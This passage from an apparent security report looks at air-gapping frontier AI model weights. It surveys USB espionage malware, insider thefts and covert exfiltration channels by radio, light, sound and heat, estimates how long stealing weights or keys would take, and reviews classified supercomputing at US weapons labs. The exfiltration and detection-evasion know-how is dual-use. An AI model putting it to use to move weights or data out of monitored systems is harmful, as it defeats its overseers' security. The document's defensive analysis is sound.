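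There is much weaker evidence that SnakeDisk, a USB worm that IBM's security researchers found in August 2025, was built for isolated networks. Mühr and Chung attributed it to a China-aligned group in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor*. SnakeDisk moves the user's files on a drive into a hidden folder and leaves a single visible program, named after the drive, to get the user to click on it. It is meant to run only in Thailand. Mühr and Chung wrote that this "seems to suggest" that the group may be trying to get into isolated systems, which government networks often use.

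One technical detail supports their guess. SnakeDisk uses a website to check which country it is in, but it runs anyway if that request fails, and on an isolated computer the request would always fail. This could be deliberate or just careless programming. However, the backdoor that SnakeDisk installs contacts its controllers over the internet, and Mühr and Chung describe no way for it to carry data back on a drive. They had one sample, which someone in Thailand had uploaded to a malware-scanning site, and no copy of the settings file that the worm needs to infect drives. On this evidence, SnakeDisk would not meet ESET's definition.

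In December 2025, the security firm Zscaler found Ruby Jumper, a campaign that targets air-gapped networks. In *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, Park (2026) attributed it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The victim opens a shortcut file, which displays a news article while it installs the malware. One component infects USB drives by hiding the user's files and replacing them with shortcuts of the same names. Another uses a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the Windows recycle bin, to carry commands into the isolated network and data out of it. The mechanism is much like that of USBStealer, which is 20 years older.

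It is less clear whether Ruby Jumper ever reached an isolated network, and Park doesn't name an isolated victim. The article, translated into Arabic from a North Korean newspaper, was about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Park thought the likely target was an individual interested in North Korea's view of events. The file that should have held the code for infecting new machines was also empty when the malware first installed it, so the attackers presumably filled it in later.

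Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) reports another recent attack, on a secure USB drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for moving files between sensitive machines. Attackers put malicious code into the drive's access software, and the code stole files from the protected area and spread to other drives of the same type. A laboratory that allows only its own drives should expect attackers to study them.

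### How much data the thieves took

None of the reports on USBStealer, ProjectSauron, GoldenJackal, SnakeDisk or Ruby Jumper gives a total for the data stolen. Figures exist for two thefts from internal networks in 2016, but neither involved USB malware.

| Case | Evidence of access to an isolated network | Data taken |
|---|---|---|
| USBStealer, from 2005 | ESET analysed the tool and its targets | No total; sought keys and a few named files |
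| ProjectSauron, 2011–2016 | Kaspersky recorded "a few cases" | No total; several hundred megabytes of hidden space per drive |
| GoldenJackal, embassy, from 2019 | ESET found most of the tools but not the one that copied files out | No total; sought files changed in the past week |
| GoldenJackal, EU government body, 2022–2024 | ESET found tools that collected files from USB drives | No total; mostly files of up to 20 MB |
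| SnakeDisk, 2025 | Purpose only inferred | None reported |
| Ruby Jumper, 2025 | Tools built for it, no confirmed victim | None reported |
| South Korean military, 2016 | Internal network, isolation doubtful | 235 GB |
| CIA development network, 2016 | Internal network, employee with access | 180 GB to 34 TB |

Stars and Stripes (2016) reported the South Korean case as the first breach of the military's internal network. The defence ministry blamed North Korea, which denied it. A member of parliament later said hackers had stolen 235 gigabytes of data, according to *North Korea 'hacked US-South Korea war plans'* (Staudenmaier, 2017). Interaksyon's *North Korea hackers stole South Korea-U.S. plans to wipe out Pyongyang’s leadership* adds that investigators had not yet identified about 80 percent of it. Hackers abroad probably took that much data over a network link, so the network was probably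 not isolated at the time.

The CIA case, which was the source of the Vault 7 documents, is closer to a theft of weights. WikiLeaks said the documents came from an "isolated, high-security network" at the agency's headquarters (Fortune, 2017). The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016 from a network where the agency developed hacking tools. Investigators could not narrow that range because the agency did not monitor what users did on the network. The network also had no effective controls on removable media, and users shared administrator passwords.

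The upper figure would be enough for more than 20 copies of Kimi K3, and the lower one for about a ninth of a copy. The CIA report also contains the only direct evidence here on whether size protects data from an insider. The finished versions of the tools were in a folder of several terabytes, about the size of a frontier model's weights. The investigators believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, because it was better protected, WikiLeaks had published older versions of the tools when newer ones would have been more useful, and the folder's size "made it harder to export". Size may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the better protection.

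The small volumes of data taken in the malware cases are also weak evidence that the size of model weights protects them. A malware developer can change a 20-megabyte limit. Spies who wanted documents and keys did not need to take more, and doing so could expose them. Kaspersky lists large volumes of stolen data among the things that had exposed earlier espionage groups, and thought that ProjectSauron's operators had learned from this.

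Time and free space are harder to get around. If a user plugs a drive into an isolated machine for five minutes a day and the malware can write 100 megabytes per second, it could move 30 gigabytes a day, and copying Kimi K3 would take 52 days. The drive would need that much free space every day, the connected computer would have to upload each load, and the copying and uploading would have to go unnoticed. At the same speed, an accomplice on site could copy the whole model to one large drive in a little over four hours, or in 26 minutes with a solid-state drive that writes a gigabyte per second.

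### What security firms can't see

Security firms find much of this malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no such reports, which ESET calls a significant blind spot. USBStealer was in use for nine years before anyone described it publicly, and ProjectSauron for four before Kaspersky found it. ESET discovered the 2019 attack on the embassy only by working backwards from tools it found in 2022.

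Three of the 17 frameworks ESET counted are known only because of the Vault 7 leak, and ESET has never found a sample of any of these three. The CIA did not notice the theft of the leaked data until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The agency's investigators wrote that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The blind spot affects some methods more than others. A connected framework leaves traces on an internet-connected computer, where antivirus software may catch it. Offline frameworks, in which a person does the work on site, involve no such computer, so they are probably more common than the record suggests. Covert physical channels are probably undercounted too, since a radio receiver outside a building would not show up in any security firm's data. But there is some evidence that they are not widely used. A covert channel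 also needs malware on the isolated machine to send the signal, and the researchers who analyzed 14 of the frameworks found no component that did so. ESET has good reason to advise defenders to deal with USB drives first.

The record may also overstate the threat, because it includes tools built to cross air gaps even if no one can show that they succeeded. Public exposure seems to hurt the attackers. According to SecurityWeek, most of the frameworks were no longer seen soon after they were exposed, probably because their operators abandoned them. Some may instead have kept running on isolated machines whose antivirus software never received the update that would have detected them.

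### From Windows desktops to Linux clusters

The machines that hold a frontier model's weights are mostly Linux servers, and nobody plugs a USB drive into one to open a document. Windows shortcut and autorun tricks do not work on them. ESET found no components for operating systems other than Windows, and Kaspersky found only Windows versions of ProjectSauron. These findings offer a laboratory limited reassurance, because the victims were mostly government offices full of Windows desktops, so attackers had little reason to write malware for other systems. Security firms' products are also much less common on Linux servers, so the firms would be less likely to find such malware there.

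Several of the methods do not depend on Windows. A collaborator who runs a program on an isolated machine does not need to exploit a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts. Staff also control a cluster from ordinary workstations, and a password stolen from one of those works on the servers too. GoldenJackal's collecting program was well suited to this because it took passwords, keys and files ending in ".sh", which are usually scripts for Linux and similar systems.

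ProjectSauron's method of spreading inside a network is its most relevant feature for an AI cluster. Kaspersky found that in several cases the attackers had added a command to the scripts administrators used to distribute legitimate software updates, so the administrators' own system installed the malware. Operators of AI clusters use similar scripts to put identical software on thousands of servers. If they bring that software in on removable media, an attacker needs to compromise only the one machine that reads the media and prepares the updates.

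## Covert channels by sound, light, heat and radio

Malware on an isolated machine can sometimes get data out without a USB drive. A working computer gives off heat, sound, light and weak radio waves, and software can vary all of them. If a nearby receiver picks up the variations, the attacker has a covert channel, a way of sending data through something not meant for communication. Researchers have spent more than a decade finding such channels and measuring their speed, and much of the work comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

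ESET found none of these covert channels in real espionage malware. However, *Fansmitter* (2016) mentions that security researchers claimed in 2013 to have found malware called BadBIOS that passed data between isolated laptops by ultrasound.

### How malware makes a computer signal

Any wire that carries a rapidly changing current gives off radio waves, so malware can send a signal by controlling what the wire carries. *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) used a computer's video output to send FM signals to an infected mobile phone. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) used the wires between the processor and the memory, and picked up their signals with a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that does most of its processing in software. *AIR-FI* (2020) also used memory, and Cyber Security News reports that ordinary Wi-Fi devices nearby can receive its signals. The fastest channel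 so far is *TrojPix*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University, which changes the pixels on a screen too slightly for anyone to see but enough to alter the radio waves from the video cable.

Electric current also creates a magnetic field, which fades quickly with distance but passes through metal that would stop radio. Xiao, Feng and Han, in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, varied the work of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models, and read the changing field with a sensor that costs about $3. Their method, MagWhisper, still worked when the computer was inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. (A later section covers shielded rooms.)

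A busy processor draws more current than an idle one. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference with a probe clamped around a power cable. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) sent a message by switching USB devices between active and inactive states, and read it from a phone's charging status or from a mouse that visibly turned on and off.

The simplest way to send data by sound is through a speaker. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) played ultrasound from a computer to an infected smartwatch on the user's wrist. Removing the speakers stops this attack, but other parts make noise too. *Fansmitter* used the cooling fans, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) used components inside the screen.

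Malware can send data by light if it controls an indicator lamp. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) used the hard-drive light, which flickers in normal use, so a user has little reason to notice the signal. In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) did the same with the rows of status lights on network equipment. Heat is the slowest medium. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) made one computer warm up and cool down so that the temperature sensors in the computer next to it registered the change.

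### What the attacker needs

All of these channels require malware already on the isolated machine, and the researchers assume it arrives by routes like those described in the last two sections. TrojPix and MagWhisper need only an ordinary user's permissions, while SPECTER needs an administrator's.

The attacker also needs a receiver within range and some way to collect the data it picks up. This can be as hard as the first infection. SmartAttack requires malware on both the computer and a smartwatch, which then passes the data on by Wi-Fi or mobile network. PowerHammer requires someone to attach a probe to the building's wiring. For xLED, the attacker has to take control of a network switch and have a camera or light sensor with a clear view of the switch's lights.

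Most channels run in one direction, so the receiver can't request lost data again. The sender can add redundant bits that let the receiver repair errors, but this slows the transfer. When Xiao and colleagues did so, their rate fell from 72 to 41 bits per second (bit/s). Finally, the signal and the malware must go unnoticed throughout the transfer, which is easy for a password but much harder for a file that takes weeks to send.

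### Reported speeds and distances

| Channel | Medium | Reported rate (bit/s) | Distance | Receiver | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojPix | Radio from video cable | 8.1 million at peak; 2 million for a 10 MB file | 20 m; 10 m | Software-defined radio | Zhang and colleagues |
| RAMBO | Radio from memory | 1,000; 100 | 3 m; 7 m | Software-defined radio | Guri |
| AirHopper | Radio from video output | 104–480 | 1–7 m | Mobile phone | Guri and colleagues |
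| AIR-FI | Radio from memory | 1–100 | Several metres | Wi-Fi device | Cyber Security News |
| MagWhisper | Magnetic field of GPU | 133; 72 | 10 cm; 35 cm | Magnetic sensor | Xiao and colleagues |
| PowerHammer | Current in wiring | 1,000; 10 | Computer's own cable; main electrical panel | Clamp-on probe | Guri and colleagues |
| SPECTER | USB power control | 0.2–1 | Phone plugged in, or line of sight | Phone, camera or observer | Choi and colleagues |
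| LED-it-GO | Hard-drive light | Up to 4,000 | Line of sight | Light sensor or camera | Guri and colleagues |
| xLED | Lights on network equipment | 10 to over 1,000 per light | Line of sight | Light sensor or camera | Guri and colleagues |
| SmartAttack | Ultrasound from speakers | Up to 50 | Over 6 m | Smartwatch | Guri |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | 0.25 | 1 m | Microphone | Xiao and colleagues |
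| BitWhisper | Heat | 1–8 per hour | Up to 40 cm | Neighbouring computer | Guri |

Each laboratory got these good results under its own conditions, and the channels rarely reached their top speed and top distance at the same time. At 50 bit/s, a laptop's ultrasound reached the watch with 12.5 percent of the bits wrong at 6 metres and was useless at 8. At 5 bit/s, it arrived without errors throughout the test. TrojPix's longest range, 208 metres outdoors, is for a single complete packet of data.

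The papers also give different rates for the same channel. In their comparison tables, Xiao and colleagues list GSMem, an earlier channel that used memory, at 2 bit/s, and Zhang and colleagues list it at 1,000 bit/s. The xLED paper gives a range of 1 to 1,000 bit/s, so the other two papers probably took figures for different receivers. Any single rate is therefore only a rough guide for a designer.

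### How long a terabyte takes

For most of these channels, 1,000 bit/s is a generous estimate. At that speed, sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 254 years. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take nearly 400 years, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

Two radio channels are far faster. Zhang and colleagues list BitJabber, a memory channel from 2020, at 300,000 bit/s over 3 metres, and their own channel, TrojPix, is 27 times faster. The table below gives the time to send a key, a full terabyte, and 10 gigabytes (GB), which is the size of that terabyte if the thief could shrink it 100-fold.

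| Rate | Example | 256-bit key | 10 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | SPECTER at its fastest | 4 minutes | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| 133 bit/s | MagWhisper | 2 seconds | 19 years | 1,900 years |
| 1,000 bit/s | RAMBO, PowerHammer | 0.26 seconds | 2.5 years | 254 years |
| 300,000 bit/s | BitJabber | Under a millisecond | 3 days | 309 days |
| 2 million bit/s | TrojPix, sending a file | Under a millisecond | 11 hours | 46 days |
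| 8.1 million bit/s | TrojPix at its peak | Under a millisecond | 2.7 hours | 11 days |

TrojPix therefore weakens the argument that covert channels are too slow for weights. The 46-day figure is better for planning because it is based on a real file that arrived without errors, although that file was only a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. The malware also stops sending whenever somebody uses the mouse or keyboard, so on a workstation idle for 16 hours a day, the transfer would take 69 days instead of 46.

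TrojPix needs a video cable and a monitor that is switched on, which is the main obstacle for a thief. Servers in an AI cluster normally run without monitors, so the malware would first have to copy the weights to a workstation. A laboratory can prevent this by ensuring that no machine with a monitor can read the weights in bulk. Shielding the cable is much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried four shielding materials, and with each one more than 91 percent of the bits still arrived correctly at 20 metres. They suggest replacing the cable with optical fibre, which does not radiate in this way.

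### A thousand machines at once

An AI cluster has many machines, and a thief might use all of them. Suppose the file shrinks 100-fold and 1,000 machines each send a separate part of it at 1,000 bit/s:

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 ÷ (1,000 machines × 1,000 bit/s) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A later section examines how much weights can actually be compressed. Even without compression, using 1,000 machines would cut the transfer time from 254 years to 93 days, so most of the reduction comes from the number of senders.

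The calculation assumes that the signals do not interfere with each other, which the experiments give good reason to doubt. With one sender, PowerHammer reached 1,000 bit/s on the cable that fed a single computer, but only 10 bit/s, with about 4 percent of the bits wrong, at the main electrical panel, where the signal mixes with noise from everything else on the wiring. A thousand senders would also have to share the same range of frequencies. The usable range in the paper is about 19 kilohertz wide, and under the paper's spacing rule a sender at 1,000 bit/s takes up about 8 kilohertz, so only two would fit. More senders would fit if each were slower, but together they would still manage only a little over 2,000 bit/s, and at that speed the compressed file would take more than a year to send. A more efficient signal could carry more data in the same range, and a probe on every machine's cable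 would avoid the sharing, but somebody would have to plant 1,000 probes.

Light suits many senders better because a camera can tell the lamps apart. Guri and colleagues tested this with the lights on a home router. A light sensor can read a single lamp at over 1,000 bit/s, but it measures only total brightness. Even if it could perfectly distinguish every level from 1,000 lamps, it would receive only about 10 bits at a time (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000). Cameras are slower per lamp, at 15 bit/s for a security camera and up to 120 bit/s for a fast action camera. With 1,000 lamps in view, a security camera would take about two months to receive 10 GB and 17 years to receive the uncompressed terabyte. An action camera would take about eight days and two years, respectively.

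This is the most plausible of the mass-sending cases, partly because a server hall may already have security cameras pointed at the racks, and Guri and colleagues warn that malware can infect the cameras too. It assumes that the cameras can tell 1,000 lamps apart from across a room, but the experiments used no more than eight. Covering the lamps with black tape would block the signal.

Servers of the same model run their memory at the same speed, so their radio signals would tend to overlap. The nearest thing to a test is in the TrojPix paper, which put up to three other monitors within half a metre of the sender. The share of correct bits fell only from 99.19 to 98.81 percent. This is a reason not to rely on background noise for protection. But the other monitors were showing ordinary content, not sending messages, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with 1,000 simultaneous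 senders.

Range is another problem for the thief. RAMBO can sustain 1,000 bit/s at up to 3 metres, so a large hall would need many receivers, and MagWhisper's magnetic sensor would need to be within about 35 centimetres of each machine. A longer-range version of MagWhisper picks up radio waves from the GPU's memory at 133 bit/s from 14 metres away, but a Faraday cage blocks this version.

Some channels make it easier than others for the transfer to escape notice. MagWhisper takes over the GPU while it sends. Its malware can pause between bits to look less busy, but Xiao and colleagues found that this lowers the data rate roughly in proportion. On a cluster where every GPU hour is expensive, 1,000 GPUs doing unexplained work should stand out. RAMBO is harder to detect because every program uses memory, and Guri's attempt to detect it by monitoring memory activity produced many false alarms.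 However, heavy work elsewhere on the machine might interrupt RAMBO's signal, so a server in the middle of a training run probably transmits poorly compared with an idle one.

The 22-hour estimate is far too low for the older channels, because the thief would need to solve interference, range and detection at once. No experiment described here has done that with even a dozen machines. One very fast channel like TrojPix is a greater concern for defenders than 1,000 slow ones.

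### Desktops and server halls

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary computers. RAMBO ran on three desktop PCs, MagWhisper on one PC with consumer graphics cards, and TrojPix on office monitors. The xLED tests used home Wi-Fi routers, which Guri and colleagues acknowledge are not typical of air-gapped networks. None of these experiments took place in a working server hall.

PowerHammer is the exception because it tested one real server, an IBM machine with a 12-core processor. The server sent 100 bit/s without errors, but at 500 bit/s about a quarter of the bits were wrong, while the desktop PC sent 1,000 bit/s without errors. One machine is weak evidence, but the result suggests that rates measured on desktops may overstate what an attacker could get from a server.

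The effect of a server hall on the other channels is hard to predict. Fans would drown out much of the sound, servers rarely have speakers, and metal racks obstruct radio. But the chips in AI servers draw more current than a home graphics card and should produce stronger magnetic fields. Nearby chips would also produce interfering fields, and Xiao and colleagues had to filter out strong magnetic noise even around a single idle PC.

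### Small secrets and incoming commands

A channel too slow to carry model weights can still carry an encryption key. Even SPECTER would transmit a 256-bit key in 4 to 21 minutes. *BeatCoin* (2018) reported that the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets on isolated computers could leak through the power lines within seconds or minutes. For an AI laboratory, the danger is greatest if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup drive, and lacks only the key. Almost any of these channels could also carry the algorithmic discoveries that Thiergart described as a couple of lines of code.

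*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to monitor the links of an AI cluster, calls it "likely futile" to try to stop every last bit. According to the paper, the remaining risk is more from secret computation inside the cluster, with only the results sent out, than from bulk theft. For instance, malware inside the network could question the model and transmit the answers. An answer of 1,000 words is about 50,000 bits and would take under a minute to send at 1,000 bit/s. A limit on outgoing data would have to be impossibly tight to prevent this, so the defense is to account for what the machines are computing.

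Signals can also travel inwards. Staat, Davidovich and Paar showed in *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) that small embedded computers with no radio can act as radio receivers, because parts of their circuit boards and chips respond slightly to radio waves. Malicious code on the device can read that response as commands. Server halls contain many embedded computers, including those in cooling systems and the controllers that manage each server. If the method works on them, an attacker could redirect or call off malware already inside the network, which Stuxnet's operators could not do.

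## Classified supercomputing at the nuclear weapons laboratories

An AI company that isolated its weights would have to run a very large computer on a network with almost no connection to the outside. Three US laboratories have done this for decades: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They look after the country's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulations to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. The simulation codes and the records of past tests are secret.

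### El Capitan and its unclassified companion

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs separate machines for unclassified and classified work. Its unclassified side is divided into a collaboration zone, for work with outside partners, and a restricted zone, which the laboratory's *Bulletin 465* describes as a small number of clusters that users can reach only with special approval and an extra login.

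El Capitan, a classified supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second, according to the laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. In May 2026 it was the world's most powerful computer on three ranking lists, according to the laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems*. Tuolumne, its largest unclassified companion, has the same design and processors (Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list*) but is a tenth of the size. The speeds of the smaller machines below come from the laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*.

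| Machine | Network | Peak speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Classified | 2,790 |
| Tuolumne | Unclassified, collaboration zone | 289 |
| RZAdams | Unclassified, restricted zone | 32 |
| RZVernal (early test machine) | Unclassified, restricted zone | 7 |

Programmers started adapting their codes before El Capitan arrived. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Level-2 Milestone 7907* explains that the laboratory installed three similar early machines, one in each unclassified zone and one on the classified network. A team could get the unclassified parts of a code working on an unclassified machine and move the code to the classified network once it ran on that type of hardware.

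El Capitan spent its first year doing unclassified work. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes deliveries from March to May 2024, the first users on the collaboration zone later that year, and formal acceptance in October. During this time the manufacturer and the laboratory ran benchmarks and unclassified physics codes, including a simulation divided into 97.5 billion cells. The move to the classified network began on 17 March 2025. *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025), a talk given to users four days earlier, warned that the machine's main file system would start empty and that no user data would survive the move. Full production was planned for September 2025, 18 months after the first delivery. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported that Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, completed its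 move to classified work in April 2013.

A year of unclassified use makes it easier for the manufacturer's engineers to fix early faults, because the machine holds no secrets yet. It also gives an attacker a year to tamper with the machine. Emptying the file system removes malicious files but not malicious firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each component. An AI company that copied this approach would need to check the firmware against a trusted version before loading any weights.

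### How files cross

Users can easily move files into the classified network at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A user puts a file in a folder on the unclassified side, and a one-way link usually delivers it within 10 to 15 minutes, according to the laboratory's manual for the service. The link has a capacity of 1 TB. For very large transfers, staff copy the files to tape and carry it across, generally within four hours. Under the manual, each user is responsible for guarding against viruses, which is a weak defense against well-hidden malware.

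Because of the one-way link, the classified network is not air-gapped in Shirey's sense, but data leaves it only when someone transfers it by hand after a review.

Most users are not allowed to send anything out. Users with permission need approval from a division or department head, renewed every year. The user submits a file and contacts a derivative classifier, a person with authority to decide whether material is secret. To prevent changes after the inspection, the classifier moves the file to an area the user cannot reach before reading it. A second classifier has to agree before staff carry the file out on tape. If the file fails, the software deletes it and overwrites the space. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory instructs reviewers to reject every binary file (one that is not plain text), although images and films have a separate process.

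This procedure acts as an egress cap because people read slowly. Someone who reads 2,000 characters a minute for eight hours gets through about a megabyte. The tape system can hold 3 TB, enough for all of Kimi K3, but a thief who converted the model's 1.56 TB into text would have to get about 2 TB of gibberish past the reviewers. Small secrets are harder to catch, and an encryption key hidden in a long table of results could easily get past two careful readers.

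### Clearances, repairs and updates

Outside firms need government approval as well as a contract. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Security Site Access* (2024) requires a firm to pass a check for foreign ownership, control or influence, and each worker to hold a personal clearance, before the firm's staff can enter certain areas unescorted. Sandia National Laboratories' *Non-Possessing Subcontractor Security Requirements Plan* (2025) covers subcontractors whose staff hold clearances but whose offices may not store or send classified information. Under the plan, those staff do their classified work at Sandia or another approved site.

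Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024) gives the fullest public account of maintenance. It is the specification for a nuclear weapons supercomputer that the laboratory now calls Mission. The document sets targets for bidders, so the actual system may differ.

The specification calls for vendor support staff with Q clearances, the department's higher level. Uncleared US citizens may help install the machine if the vendor pays for escorts. The vendor has to keep two weeks of spare parts on site, plus spare nodes (the computers that make up the machine) equal to at least 1 percent of the total. It also supplies a small separate cluster for diagnosing faulty nodes, so fewer parts have to leave the building for testing. When the machine is retired, the vendor destroys the storage media or gives them to the laboratory.

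Software changes are tested on two copies of the main machine before they reach it. Administrators first try them on a copy with at least 64 nodes, and programmers then run their own codes on a second copy with at least 200. The vendor has up to 12 months to supply new versions of ordinary software but must provide security fixes promptly.

The rules are looser for some machines. When the three laboratories were buying a set of commodity clusters, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) told bidders that it expected maintenance staff to need only badges that don't require a security clearance.

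### OpenAI's model on Venado

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia chips. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share the model, and Microsoft would help deploy it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

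Venado followed the same path as El Capitan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), it opened in April 2024 and spent a year on unclassified science before moving to a classified network, as planned from the start.

In May 2025, OpenAI's representatives and armed security brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. OpenAI has never published the size of o3, but a few people could carry the weights of what was then one of the leading models.

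Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the machine after a move "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, after a period of broader scientific use. In either case, o3 was running on a classified network by the end of August.

Scientists use the model from their desktops, much as the public uses a chatbot. The laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people came to depend on the tool surprisingly quickly. The move also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. According to Vox, this was a major reason for two new machines, Mission for weapons work and Vision for less sensitive science.

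Vox expected both to debut in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) said in July that a first server would arrive that summer for testing, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. An AI company that isolates its only large cluster would similarly cut off everyone who has to work outside it, so it should plan for two clusters.

Venado is good evidence that a frontier model can answer questions on an isolated network for users at several sites. It is much weaker evidence that isolation can protect the weights, because OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and served it to the public from its own internet-connected machines, where a thief could also have tried to steal them. The isolation at Los Alamos mainly protects the weapons data that scientists give the model.

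### Four lapses at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has lost control of secrets several times despite its separate networks. In the best-known cases, the problem was insiders and the storage media they handled, not hackers.

In 1993 and 1994, the scientist Wen Ho Lee moved about 806 megabytes of weapons codes and data from the classified system to the open one and copied most of it to portable tapes. The two systems shared storage with separate partitions, and Lee moved the files between them by relabelling them as unclassified. Lee made another tape in 1997, and investigators did not discover the copying until 1999. Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 charges, and the judge apologised for the nine months Lee had spent in jail before the plea. Investigators never found the missing tapes, which Lee said had been destroyed, and never showed that Lee had passed anything to another country.

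A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the FBI could have searched Lee's computer years earlier, because Lee had signed a form consenting to monitoring. In June 1999 a presidential advisory board under the former senator Warren Rudman called the Department of Energy a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself. Congress created the NNSA that year to run the weapons laboratories more independently of the rest of the department.

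Kimi K3 is about 1,900 times the size of what Lee copied, but portable storage has grown enough to make up the difference. Lee's method would probably fail under Livermore's current procedure, because two other people must read a file before a user can relabel it and send it out.

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff went to secure two hard drives that an emergency team used to deal with nuclear weapons and found them missing from a vault. They waited more than three weeks to tell the Department of Energy. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area investigators had already searched, and the FBI never established who had left them there.

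In July 2004 an inventory check at Los Alamos appeared to show that two classified disks were missing. The director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, partly because of a laser accident that had injured a student's eye. Investigators concluded in January 2005 that the disks had never existed, although staff had created bar codes for them. Some work took months to restart. The Government Accountability Office reported that Los Alamos put the cost of the shutdown at about $121 million, while the NNSA estimated up to $370 million. A company that tracks its drives badly could face the same choice between an expensive shutdown and ignoring a possible theft.

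In October 2006, police found classified documents from Los Alamos National Laboratory, on a USB drive and on paper, at a home in Los Alamos. A contractor's employee, whose job was to scan old records, had taken them home. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the laboratory had left some ports on classified computers usable and some equipment racks unlocked.

The energy secretary had already announced in May 2004 that the department would move classified desktop work to diskless workstations within five years. A diskless workstation has a screen, a keyboard and a network connection but no drive, and all files stay on central servers. If it also has no usable ports, malware like Agent.btz cannot get in and an insider cannot plug in a drive. The 2006 case shows that such a plan does little to protect a site that has not finished carrying it out. Rules also require laboratory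 subcontractors to report any unneeded port that has not been physically disabled, and to make it physically impossible to move media from a classified machine to an unclassified one in the same work area.

### What an AI company could copy

| | Weapons laboratories | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 18,000 at Los Alamos; clearances for classified work | Thousands, many of them not US citizens |
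| Software | Vendor updates tested on two smaller copies first | Researchers change code every day |
| Outside data | Largely their own test records and simulations | Large, frequent deliveries of training data |
| Hardware | Machines last three to five years | New chips arrive continually |
| Users | Cleared scientists | The paying public |

A company would struggle to copy the laboratories' security clearances, because it cannot grant them itself and the government generally gives them only to US citizens. A better approach is to keep the group with direct access to the weights small and vet its members strictly. The laboratories' large workforces are still encouraging, because they show that isolation does not have to limit a project to a few dozen people.

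The three-step test of software changes would work well for operating systems, drivers and firmware, where a bad update could stop the whole cluster or let an attacker in. The outer copies could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so engineers without access to the secret weights could find most faults. Researchers who rewrite their training code several times a day could not wait for this process, so they would need to write and test that code inside the isolated network.

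Moving training data into an air-gapped network looks manageable. GPT-4's training reportedly needed 10 TB, which Livermore's one-way link could carry in about ten transfers. Video would need far more transfers, but a company could build a faster link. Inspecting that much data for malicious content would be harder than moving it.

Hardware turnover would be a greater burden for an AI company than for the laboratories. If the company's hardware lasted three to five years, a delay as long as the 18 months between El Capitan's first delivery and planned production would take up 30 to 50 percent of its life. El Capitan did useful unclassified work for part of that time, and a company could likewise use a new cluster for less sensitive models before moving it inside the air gap. Los Alamos limited the machine in its specification to 20 megawatts, while AI companies build sites that use many times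 as much power and would have correspondingly more parts to store and more repair staff to vet.

The laboratories offer no precedent for serving a model to the public. Their reviewers can handle research summaries and tables of results, but a reviewer who reads a megabyte a day could approve only about 150 chatbot answers of 1,000 words each. Livermore also requires two reviewers for every file.

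## Deciding what goes inside the isolated network

The weapons laboratories isolate whatever the government classifies, but an AI company has to choose for itself what to put behind an air gap. The choice depends on how much harm a thief could do with each asset and how easily the asset could get out.

### An inventory by size and harm

The table uses 1,000 bit/s, a generous speed for most covert channels, to compare how well size protects each asset.

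| Asset | Size | Time to send at 1,000 bit/s | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1.56 TB for Kimi K3 | Nearly 400 years | A working model |
| Fine-tuning add-on | 10 to 200 MB | 22 hours to 19 days | A specialised skill, if the thief has the original model |
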